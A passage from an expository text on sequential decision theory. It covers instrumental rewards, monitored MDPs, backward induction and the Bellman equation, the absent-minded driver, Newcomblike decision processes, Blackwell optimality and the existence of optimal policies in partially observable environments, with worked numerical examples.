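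Kosoy considers the reward function in this example defective, because no experiment could ever provide information about the reward. It is as if Alice cared about a being whose existence and condition made no difference to anything in the world. Kosoy therefore assigns rewards to instrumental states, which are defined by their observable consequences. An instrumental state specifies the probability of each percept after each action, now and at every later step. The good and bad states in the example have identical observable consequences, so they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. A key in the left drawer and a key in the right drawer are different instrumental states, because opening a drawer would distinguish them, even if the agent never opens one.

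An instrumental reward function must be continuous, and the reward it assigns to a probabilistic mixture of two states must be the average of their rewards, weighted by the same probabilities. Kosoy requires this averaging because no experiment can distinguish such a mixture from a lottery between the two states. The expected reward after a given record therefore depends only on the probabilities of later percepts. The percept-only description contains these probabilities, so it can represent instrumental rewards without hidden states, even though the agent does not perceive those rewards.

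Kosoy proves that every instrumental reward function has a matching experiment, which ends with probability 1 and whose result equals, on average, the reward of the state in which it began. Performing the experiment may require the agent to give up reward. Kosoy imagines a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, which it does inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the tools move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The machine can test its methods this way but has to keep the shutter closed most of the time, so it doesn't see most of what it values.

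Hidden rewards may also slow learning. For agents that observe states but not rewards, Kosoy derives an upper bound on regret that shrinks roughly with the cube root of 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. The corresponding bound for visible rewards shrinks roughly with the square root. If 1 − γ is one millionth, the bounds are roughly 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. Since these are upper bounds, they do not prove that hidden rewards must slow learning.

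In a monitored MDP, a separate process called the monitor determines which rewards the agent sees. For instance, the agent may see them only after pressing a button or in places with the right instruments. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, point out that optimism, a common method of exploration, can fail when rewards are sometimes unobservable. An optimistic agent assumes that an action it knows little about is good, so it tries the action and learns its reward. But if the reward appears only after the agent has pressed a button, and pressing it carries a small known penalty, the agent may never press it. It then keeps repeating an action whose reward it cannot see and remains just as uncertain. Parisi and colleagues propose a different exploration strategy, which is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy even when rewards are not always observable. *Model-Based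 Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers rewards that the agent may never be able to observe and uses a worst-case standard, minimax-optimality, for these cases.

Kosoy concedes that instrumental rewards do not seem to cover every reasonable goal. For example, a bodyguard robot might have to destroy itself to save the person it protects. It would then receive no more percepts, so it could not observe whether the person survived.

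## Why observed outcomes allow optimal behaviour to be built backwards, one step at a time

An agent that observes every outcome can find an optimal policy by starting with the last choice and working towards the first. This method, backward induction, works because the agent will know what has happened by the time it makes its last choice. It can decide in advance what it would do in each case, work out what each case is worth, and use these values to decide what to do at the previous step.

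### A drawer that jams

Suppose the cabinet has glass fronts, but the drawers are stiff. A drawer jams with probability 0.2 each time the agent tries to open it. The agent can decline at the start and take 0.6. After one jam, it can give up and take 0.6, or try again, which subtracts 0.1 from its payoff. After a second jam, it has to take 0.6. Opening the empty drawer is never the best choice, so we can leave it out.

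The last choice comes after the first jam. A second attempt yields the key with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0.6, in both cases less the cost:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.82

This beats 0.6, so the agent should try again. The number 0.82 now stands for everything that can happen after a jam, and the value of the first attempt follows from it:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.964

The worst-case rule leads to a different policy. The agent should stop after the first jam and take 0.6, because a second attempt might jam too and leave it with 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

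| Choice | Expected utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| After one jam: try again | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| After one jam: take 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| At the start: try the drawer, then choose best | 0.964 | 0.6 |
| At the start: decline | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A second attempt has the higher expected utility whenever the probability of a jam is below 0.75. The worst-case rule rejects it whenever a jam is possible, however unlikely. At the start, the rule ranks trying and declining equally.

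### The general argument

Let V(h) be the most that the agent can achieve once the run h has occurred. If h is complete, V(h) is simply its utility U(h). Otherwise, in a stochastic environment,

V(h) = max over a of Σ μ(x | h, a) · V(h, a, x)

where (h, a, x) is the run h extended by the action a and the outcome x, and the sum covers all outcomes. In a set-valued environment, a minimum replaces the weighted sum:

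V(h) = max over a of [min V(h, a, x), over all x in τ(h, a)]

These are two forms of the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. They rest on four premises:

1. The agent observes each outcome before it acts again.
2. It has perfect recall, so it can still use this knowledge later.
3. The environment responds to the agent's actions and not to its policy. What the agent would do after one outcome has no effect on how likely that outcome is, or on what happens after the others.
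4. The value of an action depends only on the values of the situations it can lead to, and raising one of these never lowers it. Both the expectation and the minimum have this property.

Suppose V is correct for every run one step longer than h. A policy that takes action a after h can then get at most V(h, a, x) after each outcome x. By the fourth premise, its value after h is at most what the formula gives for a, and so at most V(h). To reach V(h), the agent takes an action with the largest value and then follows the best continuation for whichever outcome occurs. By the first two premises, it can follow a different continuation after each outcome, and by the third, combining these continuations in one policy doesn't change what each is worth. Since V is correct for complete runs, repeating this step shows that it is correct back to the start.

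The argument also requires a last step to start from and, for each maximum, an action that attains it. Without these, an optimal policy may not exist, as with the agent whose reward keeps growing while it waits.

LaValle's *Nondeterministic case* reaches the worst-case equation from the opposite direction. It writes the cost of the best plan as a minimum over the robot's first action, then a maximum over nature's first action, then a minimum over the robot's second action, and so on to the end. A recurrence splits this expression into single steps. At each step, nature's maximum comes after the robot's minimum because nature already knows the robot's action when it chooses, as in *Introducing Sequential Games Against Nature*.

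Working backwards takes far less computation than checking every policy. With two states, three actions and ten steps, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, deterministic policies that depend on the state and the step. Backward induction evaluates only 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 combinations of state, action and step. According to *Algorithms for Computing Feedback Plans*, the method can easily solve problems with thousands or even millions of states.

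### What the optimal policy looks like

Under expected utility, an optimal plan stays optimal after every outcome that has a positive probability. Otherwise, the agent could raise the value at the start by replacing only the part of the plan after that outcome. In the jamming example, giving up after the first jam loses 0.82 − 0.6 = 0.22 at that point. Since a jam has probability 0.2, this lowers the value at the start by 0.044, from 0.964 to 0.92.

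The result is weaker under the worst-case rule: at least one optimal policy stays optimal after every outcome, but not all of them do. Suppose the agent, once the drawer is open, can pick up the key for 1 or leave it for 0.6. A policy that leaves the key, and takes 0.6 after a jam, has a worst case of 0.6. No policy has a better worst case, so this one is optimal at the start, although it gets 0.4 less than it could whenever the drawer opens. Backward induction never produces such a policy, because it selects the best action after every outcome.

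The agent gains nothing by picking an action at random, because the value of a random choice is an average of the actions' values, which can't exceed the largest of them. After a jam, tossing a coin between trying again and stopping has an expected utility of 0.71, which is less than the better action's 0.82. Under the worst-case rule, randomising brings no gain only if nature chooses after the agent has acted, as LaValle's table of costs showed.

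In an MDP, the agent also needs very little memory. If utility is a sum of rewards and k steps remain, the Bellman equation becomes

Vₖ(x) = max over a of Σ μ(x′ | x, a) · [r(x, a, x′) + Vₖ₋₁(x′)]

where r is the reward and V₀ is 0. The right-hand side contains the current state x and the number of remaining steps, but nothing about how the agent got there. The best action therefore depends only on the state and the time. Time matters because an agent that can either cut wood or sharpen its saw should never spend its last step sharpening. With an infinite horizon and a constant discount factor, the future looks the same from every step, so time drops out too. If there are finitely many states and actions, a memoryless deterministic policy is then optimal.

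This holds only if the state contains everything relevant. In the jamming example, the position of the key is not enough, because the agent may try again after one jam but not after two. Adding the number of jams to the state solves this, as adding a record of used actions did in the environment of Laurence and colleagues.

### Hidden keys and a dislike of spread

The first premise fails if the fronts are wood, because the agent can't see where the key lands. In the original cabinet without jams, each of the two states has an action worth 1, so applying the Bellman equation to the states gives the shake a value of 1. But if the key lands on the left with probability 0.7, the agent can expect at most 0.7. To work backwards correctly, it has to replace the states with its beliefs about them.

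The fourth premise fails for some natural ways of judging a policy. Suppose the designer of the jamming cabinet's agent dislikes unpredictable results and ranks policies by their expected utility minus ten times the variance, a standard measure of spread. Before the first attempt, the plan to try again after a jam gives a utility of 1, 0.9 or 0.5, with probabilities 0.8, 0.16 and 0.04. This plan scores about 0.86 and the plan to stop after a jam scores about 0.66, so the agent should intend to try again. But once a jam has happened, a second attempt scores about 0.56 and stopping scores 0.6, so the agent should stop.

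The agent's preference changes after the jam even though its memory and senses are working. At the start, a second attempt seems to reduce the spread of outcomes, because it usually gives 0.9, close to the 1 that the agent would get without a jam. Once the drawer has jammed, the agent can no longer get 1, so the second attempt is just a gamble, and the alternative is a certain 0.6. Solving the last choice first would therefore give the wrong plan, as judged from the start.

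### A driver who cannot count exits

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a case in which only perfect recall is missing. A driver sits in a bar, planning the way home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (utility 0), the second leads home (utility 4), and the road ends at a motel (utility 1) if the driver takes neither. The exits look the same, and the driver knows that on reaching one it will be impossible to remember whether there was an earlier one.

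No chance event occurs on this road. A driver who could remember would work backwards: exit at the second exit, since 4 is more than 1, and therefore continue at the first. But this plan requires different actions at two exits that the absent-minded driver cannot tell apart. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected utility is

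4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomising now beats both deterministic policies.

Randomising helps because the same probability p applies twice on one trip, which is why p appears squared. Piccione and Rubinstein use "absentmindedness" to mean that an agent passes through two decision points in a single run without being able to tell them apart. They prove that randomising brings no gain without absentmindedness, because expected utility is then linear in the probability of each action at any one decision point, so the agent can shift all the probability to the best action without loss. Conversely, for any decision problem with absentmindedness, one can choose utilities that make randomising strictly better.

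Other kinds of forgetting don't make randomising useful, but they can make the step-by-step method fail. Suppose an agent chooses L or R, forgets its choice, and then chooses l or r. The utility is 2 for R followed by r, 1 for L followed by l, and 0 otherwise. If the agent plans L and l, changing either choice alone lowers its utility from 1 to 0, so it won't find the better plan of R and r by checking one choice at a time. With perfect recall, the agent can plan to follow R with r, which makes R the better first choice.

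The driver's best plan also fails to stay optimal. Under that plan, the driver reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. On reaching an exit, it seems reasonable to think that it is the first with probability 3/5. If the driver could now choose a new p for this exit and any later one, its expected utility would be

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

The original p = 2/3 gives 1.6, but p = 1/3 gives 1.8. The driver therefore wants to change the plan, although everything that has happened was certain to happen. This can't occur with perfect recall, because a plan is then optimal if and only if the agent has no reason to switch at any point it reaches. The only plan the driver would not want to change is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth only about 1.19 when evaluated in the bar.

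The calculation depends on what the driver may assume about the other exit. If the driver treats behaviour there as fixed by the original plan and reconsiders only the present action, exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6, so there is no reason to deviate. Piccione and Rubinstein find some appeal in both ways of reasoning and don't consider either universally valid. A reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accepts that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ, but denies that this is a paradox or an inconsistency.

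This dispute concerns how the driver should reason on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein regard committing to the plan that is best in the bar as obviously the right rule, and that plan yields 4/3. It yields less than 4 only because the driver lacks memory. He could restore that memory by moving a coin from one pocket to the other at the first exit, but they exclude such aids from the model.

### When the environment responds to the policy

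A self-driving car that always drives carefully may invite other drivers to cut in front of it. An experiment that chose careful or aggressive driving at random each day would not detect this effect, because other drivers wouldn't know which style the car was using. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to motivate Newcomblike decision processes. These generalise MDPs by letting the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action, and this dependence on the policy breaks the third premise.

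The name comes from Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box that contains 1,000 dollars. A predictor has put 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Bell and colleagues use smaller numbers. If the policy takes only the opaque box with probability p, that action has an expected reward of 10p, and taking both boxes has an expected reward of 10p + 5. Taking both is better by 5 under every policy. But the value of the policy as a whole is

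p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

which is largest at p = 1. The optimal policy takes only the opaque box and gets 10.

The Bellman equation fails here because it requires the value of the optimal policy, which is 10, to equal the value of the best action under that policy, which is 15. The agent cannot collect the 15 by changing its action, because that would change its policy and therefore the contents of the box. The failure depends on how the prediction works. An ordinary MDP can represent the problem if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably.

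Another of their examples, Death in Damascus, shows that the optimal policy may have to randomise. The agent stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo, and Death chooses each city with the same probability as the agent's policy. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. If it stays with probability q, its expected reward is 20q(1 − q), so the policy's probability enters the calculation twice, as on the highway. Both deterministic policies have an expected reward of 0, while choosing each city with probability 1/2 gives 5.

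This matters for value-based learning agents, which estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, every action the policy takes must be among the best actions given that policy. They call such a policy ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so the agent can converge only to a value of 5, half the attainable value.

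Every Newcomblike decision process whose probabilities and rewards vary continuously with the policy has a ratifiable policy, but some learning agents never converge to it or to any other policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. An ε-greedy agent takes the action that currently looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise explores. As ε shrinks, its policy stays close to always choosing one city or the other, so it can't converge to the even mixture.

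A softmax agent mixes more smoothly, giving each action a probability that rises with its estimated value. A temperature parameter controls how strongly it favours the action with the highest estimate. In experiments with an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, where the optimal policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, softmax agents reliably converged to that policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions, the Repellor Problem, in which the only ratifiable policy is again an even mixture. When its policy is near that mixture, a softmax agent learns to move away from it, and they prove that the policy almost surely does not converge.

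The same may happen in less contrived games. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent. In five runs, an ε-greedy agent kept switching between moves in ever longer cycles, so even the overall frequencies of its moves did not appear to settle. Bell and colleagues conjecture non-convergence in this game but have not proved it.

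They expect most real environments to be only partly Newcomblike. Most things around a self-driving car respond to its movements, not its reputation. Where the policy does matter, one can still compare whole policies, as in the formula 5 + 5p. Learners that assign values directly to policies usually find the best one they consider, but this takes more work than choosing one action at a time.

### Which policies are optimal for something

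Usually one starts with an environment and looks for a policy that is optimal in it. In *Formalising the intentional stance*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) also do the reverse, starting with a system's behaviour and looking for environments in which it would be optimal. At each step, an environment in their sense produces a percept and a separate signal, hidden from the agent, that indicates success or no success. The agent is optimal if it maximises the probability of at least one success.

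An analogue of Bellman's principle holds in this setting. After an action and a percept, the rest of an optimal policy is optimal for an updated environment. The update is Bayesian conditioning on the action, the percept and the assumption that no success has occurred yet, even if one has. The agent should plan for the case in which it has not succeeded, because if it has, nothing it does later can matter.

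In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give an example of what goes wrong when the agent doesn't observe outcomes. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and succeeds with probability 3/4 at each step. It must play 0 until its first success and 1 afterwards, and a wrong action removes all later chances of success. Always playing 0 is optimal, since it leads to at least one success with probability 1. After the first step, conditioning only on what the agent has seen gives a 3/4 probability that the environment now requires 1. In the updated environment, always playing 1 succeeds with probability 15/16 and always playing 0 with probability 13/16. Switching to 1 would still be a mistake, because it adds successes only where the agent already has one. Ordinary conditioning works again if one first rewrites the environment so that no success can follow another,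 which leaves every policy's value unchanged.

The proof of the principle uses the same replacement argument as before. If the rest of the policy were not optimal, replacing it with a better continuation after that record would improve the whole policy. The argument works for any class of policies closed under such replacements, including the class of all policies. It can fail for policies with limited memory, which may be unable to recognise when to switch to the new continuation.

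McGregor and colleagues also prove that a policy is deterministic exactly when some environment with a success condition makes it uniquely optimal. For a randomising policy, the reason is again averaging. It is a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well. For a deterministic policy, they construct a suitable environment:

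- At each step, every percept is possible and success occurs with probability 3/4.
- This continues as long as the agent does what the given policy would do.
- After any deviation, success never occurs again.

The given policy succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy deviates somewhere with positive probability, possibly before its first success, and so has a positive probability of failing.

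The equivalence can fail if we compare only policies of a restricted kind. In one version of the absent-minded driver problem, the road has infinitely many identical exits and only the second counts as success. A memoryless driver who continues past each exit with probability p succeeds with probability p(1 − p). This is highest only at p = 1/2, so the unique optimal memoryless policy is a randomising one.

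McGregor and colleagues describe the result for unrestricted policies as a kind of no-go theorem for attempts to tell agents from other systems by their behaviour alone. Even a broken thermostat that always sends the same command is uniquely optimal for some environment. This is possible because the observer can choose both the environment and the goal, and the proof uses an environment that rewards the given behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's goal from its behaviour, the environment is usually known, so the observer can vary only the goal.

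## When an optimal agent exists, and when there are only near-optimal ones

If the interaction can go on forever, backward induction has no last step to start from, and an optimal policy may not exist. Whether one exists depends on whether the agent observes outcomes, whether it discounts future rewards, and whether there are finitely many states and actions.

### Finite and discounted: an optimal policy either way

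A stochastic environment with finitely many states, actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a constant discount factor γ below 1 has an optimal policy, whether or not the agent sees the states. Sinha and Mahajan (2024) remark in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* that its existence is not immediately obvious when states are hidden. There are two standard proofs.

The first proof treats the Bellman equation as a way of improving guesses. Start with any guess V of what each state is worth, and calculate a new guess from it:

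(TV)(x) = max over a of Σ μ(x′ | x, a) · [r(x, a, x′) + γV(x′)]

If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the new guesses differ by at most γd, because averaging and taking the maximum can't widen the gap and discounting multiplies it by γ. With γ = 0.9, a gap of 1 falls below 0.01 after 44 rounds. The update is therefore a contraction, and repeating it from any starting guess converges to the same function, which satisfies the Bellman equation exactly and gives the optimal value of every state. Since there are finitely many actions, some action attains the maximum in each state, and a policy that always takes such an action is optimal.

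The proof relies on the number of actions being finite, but not the number of states, so it also works when the states are hidden and the agent's belief states take their place, even though there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Sinha and Mahajan give a more general version, in which the agent may replace its record with any summary that, together with the action, determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the next summary. Solving the Bellman equation for such summaries gives a policy that is optimal among all policies, including those that use the whole record.

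The second proof doesn't need beliefs. Take a sequence of deterministic policies whose values approach the supremum. There are only finitely many ways to act at the first step, so infinitely many of these policies agree there. Infinitely many of those also agree at the second step, and so on. These agreed choices define a limit policy. For every n, it agrees for the first n steps with policies whose values are arbitrarily close to the supremum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two policies that agree for n steps differ in value by at most γⁿ/(1 − γ), which is less than 0.0003 for γ = 0.9 and n = 100. This bound goes to 0 as n grows, so the limit policy attains the supremum.

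This argument works because the set of policies is compact, meaning that every sequence of policies has a subsequence with a limit in the set, and the value is continuous, meaning that it doesn't jump at the limit. Compactness follows from finiteness, and continuity follows from discounting. The argument doesn't depend on observation. It also covers worst-case values in set-valued environments, because if two policies agree for n steps and nature responds to both in the same way, their runs agree for n steps too.

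If the horizon is finite, an optimal agent exists without any continuity assumption, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare, as in Hutter's basic setting.

### A reward that grows with waiting

An agent that sees everything may still have no optimal policy. Suppose it can stop at any step t = 1, 2, 3, … for a reward of 1 − 1/t, and receives nothing if it never stops. As in Lattimore and Hutter's environment without discounting, stopping one step later is always better, so no policy attains the supremum of 1. For any ε > 0, stopping at step 1/ε or later comes within ε of it.

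As t grows, the policies "stop at step t" converge to never stopping. Their values approach 1, but never stopping is worth 0, so the value jumps at the limit. Discounting removes the jump because the values of these policies then approach 0 as well. With a deadline, the optimal policy is to stop at the last permitted step.

The example needs infinitely many states, because the reward depends on how much time has passed. If there are finitely many states and the agent only wants to reach a goal, an optimal policy always exists when the agent observes the state, but may not exist when the state is hidden.

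### Looking once more

In a variant of the cabinet example, the key is equally likely to be in either of the two drawers, and the agent can no longer decline and take 0.6. It gets a reward of 1 for opening the drawer that holds the key and 0 otherwise. Before opening a drawer, it can look through a cloudy pane as often as it likes. Each look independently indicates the correct drawer with probability 0.8. Looking doesn't reduce the reward, and the agent doesn't discount later rewards.

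After one look, the agent finds the key with probability 0.8. After three looks, it can follow the majority, which is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. Five looks give about 0.942 and seven about 0.967. A fixed even number of looks is no better than one fewer, because the last look either leaves the majority unchanged or produces a tie.

The agent can use its looks more efficiently if it keeps looking until one drawer is ahead by k indications. Each indication multiplies the odds for its drawer by 4, so the leading drawer then contains the key with probability 4ᵏ/(4ᵏ + 1). Stopping at a lead of two gives 0.941 after about 2.9 looks on average, which is nearly the probability that five fixed looks give. Stopping at a lead of three gives 0.985 after about 4.8 looks on average.

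The supremum of expected utility is 1, but no policy reaches it, so there is no optimal policy. Whenever the agent opens a drawer, it has looked only finitely often, so there is still some chance that the key is in the other one. If it never opens a drawer, it gets nothing. If the pane were clear, the agent would open the correct drawer at once and get 1. The states, drawers and utilities are the same in both cases, so whether an optimal policy exists depends only on what the agent can observe.

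Discounting again restores an optimal policy. If each look multiplies the later reward by 0.9, the agent should look once and open the indicated drawer, for a value of 0.72. If the factor is 0.99, it should keep looking until one drawer has been indicated three more times than the other, for a value of about 0.94. Subtracting a small fixed amount from the reward for each look has a similar effect, because it makes endless looking worse than guessing.

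There can be only near-optimal agents even when percepts carry no information. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the agent perceives nothing and can only wait or commit. Each wait has some chance of moving the environment from its initial state to a second one. Committing in the second state reaches the goal, but committing earlier makes the goal permanently unreachable. If each wait causes the move with probability 1/2, committing after n waits succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Ten waits give about 0.999, but no number of waits gives 1.

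A memoryless policy can also succeed with probability close to 1 by committing with a small probability ε at every step. With the same chance of 1/2, it succeeds with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is about 0.98 for ε = 0.01 and approaches 1 as ε shrinks. But at ε = 0, the agent waits forever and never succeeds.

Asadi and colleagues call a goal almost-surely reachable if a single policy reaches it with probability 1, and limit-surely reachable if policies can reach it with probability arbitrarily close to 1. They note that the two coincide in MDPs with observed states and differ in POMDPs. In a finite MDP, any policy can be matched or beaten by one of finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so the best of these is optimal. An agent that can't see the state must act on its beliefs, of which there may be infinitely many. In the example, every further wait leads to a new and slightly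 better belief. Observing the state helps because it keeps the number of situations finite, but only if the environment has finitely many states.

### Agents that hardly discount

A designer may not know which discount factor γ to use, except that it should be close to 1. Suppose an agent can either receive 0.6 at every step, or receive nothing at the first step and 1 at every later one. The discounted totals are 0.6/(1 − γ) and γ/(1 − γ), so the second option is better for every γ above 0.6. A policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 is called Blackwell-optimal, after the statistician David Blackwell.

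Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy, as *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) recounts. For each discount factor γ, at least one of the finitely many deterministic memoryless policies is optimal. The value of each policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies can cross only finitely often unless they are always equal. The discount factors therefore divide into finitely many intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each. The policy for the last interval, which extends up to 1, is Blackwell-optimal. It also has the highest long-run average reward per step, so every finite MDP has an average-optimal policy too.

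When states are hidden, a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, by Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, gives an example with two states and two actions. We can picture it as a machine that starts out broken. At each step, the agent either repairs the machine or runs it. A repair earns nothing and fixes a broken machine with probability 1/2. Running the machine earns 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and a working machine never breaks. The agent sees neither the machine's condition nor its earnings.

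For a fixed discount factor, the best policy is to repair the machine some number of times and then run it forever. The table gives the best number of repairs and the value if the agent could see whether the machine works. The values are discounted totals multiplied by 1 − γ, so earning 1 at every step has a value of 1.

| Discount factor | Best number of repairs, condition hidden | Value, condition hidden | Value, condition seen |
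|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.638 | 0.818 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 0.927 | 0.980 |
| 0.999 | 9 | 0.989 | 0.998 |

An agent that sees the machine's condition follows the same policy for every discount factor in the table, which is to repair the machine until it works, then run it. An agent that can't see the condition has to make more repairs as the discount factor rises, so no single number of repairs is best for all discount factors close to 1. Running the machine between repairs doesn't help. Swapping a run with the repair that follows it makes the machine more likely to work when the agent runs it, and this outweighs the delay when the discount factor is close enough to 1.

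An optimal policy for the long-run average still exists in this example. The agent can keep repairing the machine forever, but less and less often, for instance at steps 1, 4, 9 and 16. The probability that the machine is still broken and the share of steps spent on repairs then both approach 0, so the average reward approaches 1.

In other POMDPs, no policy is optimal even for long-run average reward. Suppose the wait-or-commit environment gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The expected average reward is then the probability of reaching the goal, which can come arbitrarily close to 1 but never equals it.

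Every finite POMDP still has near-optimal policies. Rosenberg and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0, some policy is within ε of the optimal value for all discount factors close enough to 1, and also for the average reward over every sufficiently long finite horizon. They leave open whether a single policy can always do this for every ε at once. A single policy can do so in the machine example, where rarer and rarer repairs suffice. But the wait-or-commit environment with payments shows that this is not always possible, because every policy there falls short of 1 by some fixed amount.

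The proof uses the compactness of the set of beliefs. With finitely many states, a belief is a finite list of probabilities, so finitely many small regions cover all possible beliefs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's average rewards from two starting beliefs differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Beliefs in the same region therefore have similar values.

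An environment with infinitely many states may lack this structure even if the agent observes everything. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an example by Lehrer and Sorin with countably many states, finitely many actions and no chance events. The optimal discounted value approaches one number as the discount factor approaches 1, but the optimal average reward approaches a different number as the horizon grows. For small ε, no policy in this example meets the near-optimality standard that Rosenberg and colleagues prove can be met in every finite POMDP, where the agent may not observe the state.

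Near-optimal policies also need only finite memory. *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) proves that for every finite POMDP and every ε > 0, some policy with finitely many memory states comes within ε of the best long-run average. An agent that perceives nothing can come this close by repeating a fixed cycle of actions after an initial phase. Repairing the machine ten times and then running it forever has this form and earns an average of 0.999. Earning exactly 1 requires unlimited memory, because the agent has to keep lengthening the gaps between repairs.

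This result depends on the kind of utility. Chatterjee and colleagues contrast it with parity objectives, which concern the states that a run visits infinitely often. For some parity objectives, an agent that perceives nothing can succeed with probability 1 by using a policy with infinite memory, while every policy with finite memory succeeds with probability 0.

Blackwell's theorem can also fail in a credal environment with observed states. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives an example where two actions have the same worst-case long-run average, but the better action under discounting changes infinitely often as γ approaches 1. The worst case over an infinite set of distributions need not be a ratio of polynomials, so the argument about finitely many crossings does not apply. No policy is Blackwell-optimal in this environment, not even one that uses the whole run.

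*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) extends the concept to agents that care about risk as well as average reward. In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2026) ask when an agent that doesn't know the environment's law can stop learning after finitely many steps and name a Blackwell-optimal policy.

### Infinitely many states, actions and readings

If states and actions vary continuously, as a robot's position and speed do, continuity conditions can take the place of finiteness. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky (2014), in *Partially Observable Total-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities*, work with costs that the agent wants to minimise. For observed states, an optimal memoryless policy exists under three conditions:

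- Either the agent discounts and costs have a lower bound, or no cost is ever negative.
- The transition probabilities are weakly continuous: a small change in the state or action causes only a small change in the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state.
- If a sequence of states converges and the costs of the actions taken there stay bounded, those actions have a limit point, and the cost does not jump upwards there.

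The third condition excludes cases where the agent can choose any positive whole number i and receives 1 − 1/i, so every choice is worse than the next.

The first condition allows an agent that doesn't discount, provided costs are never negative. In the stopping problem, if stopping at step t has a cost of 1/t and never stopping has no cost, the best policy is never to stop. If the only cost in the drawer problem is 1 for opening the wrong drawer, the agent can avoid it by looking through the cloudy pane forever. Neither problem had an optimal policy in its earlier version because endless delay was the worst result.

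When states are hidden, Feinberg and colleagues also require the probabilities of percepts to be continuous in total variation. This means that a small change in the state or action changes the probability of any set of percepts by at most a small amount, with the same bound for all sets. If there are finitely or countably many percepts, it is enough for the probability of each one to vary continuously with the state and action.

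An example credited to Huizhen Janey Yu shows why weak continuity of the percepts is not enough. We can describe it as a detector for the key, which is equally likely to be in either drawer. The agent sets a dial to a number a between 0 and 1. The detector then reads 0 if the key is on the left, and a random number between 0 and a if it is on the right. Any setting above 0 almost surely reveals where the key is, while a setting of 0 reveals nothing. As a shrinks, the two kinds of reading get closer together, but the agent learns just as much from them until a reaches 0.

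This example has no optimal policy if the agent gets 1 for finding the key and loses a for setting the detector's dial to a. Any positive setting then yields 1 − a, while a setting of 0 leaves the agent to guess, for an expected reward of 1/2. The agent should therefore choose the smallest positive setting, but there isn't one. Discounting can't help, because the agent takes only one reading and opens one drawer. If the agent could see the key, its optimal policy would be to set the dial to 0 and open the correct drawer, for a reward of 1.

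Setwise continuity, which lies between weak continuity and continuity in total variation, is also too weak. It requires the probability of each fixed set of percepts to vary continuously, but allows some sets to converge much more slowly than others. Feinberg and colleagues construct a detector that satisfies it. If the key is on the left, the reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the key is on the right, the setting 1/n divides this range into 2ⁿ equal strips, and the reading falls only in every second one. As n grows, the probability of any fixed set of readings approaches its value for a key on the left. But at every setting 1/n, a reading in one of the gaps rules out the right drawer, and any other reading raises the probability that the key is on the right from 1/2 to 2/3. At the limiting setting of 0, there are no strips and the reading carries no information.

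## Sets of distributions and consistency over time

An agent that doesn't know which of several distributions governs its environment can abandon its own plan, even if it observes every outcome and forgets nothing. Backward induction assumes that improving what follows one outcome never lowers the value of the whole plan. That assumption can fail when the agent values a plan by its lowest expectation over the set of distributions.

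### A bet on an urn

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins 1. If not, the agent bets on red or black and wins 1 if the bet is correct.

Planning to bet on black amounts to betting on "black or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportion. Planning to bet on red amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which may win with probability as low as 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls. An agent that maximises its lowest expected utility therefore plans to bet on black.

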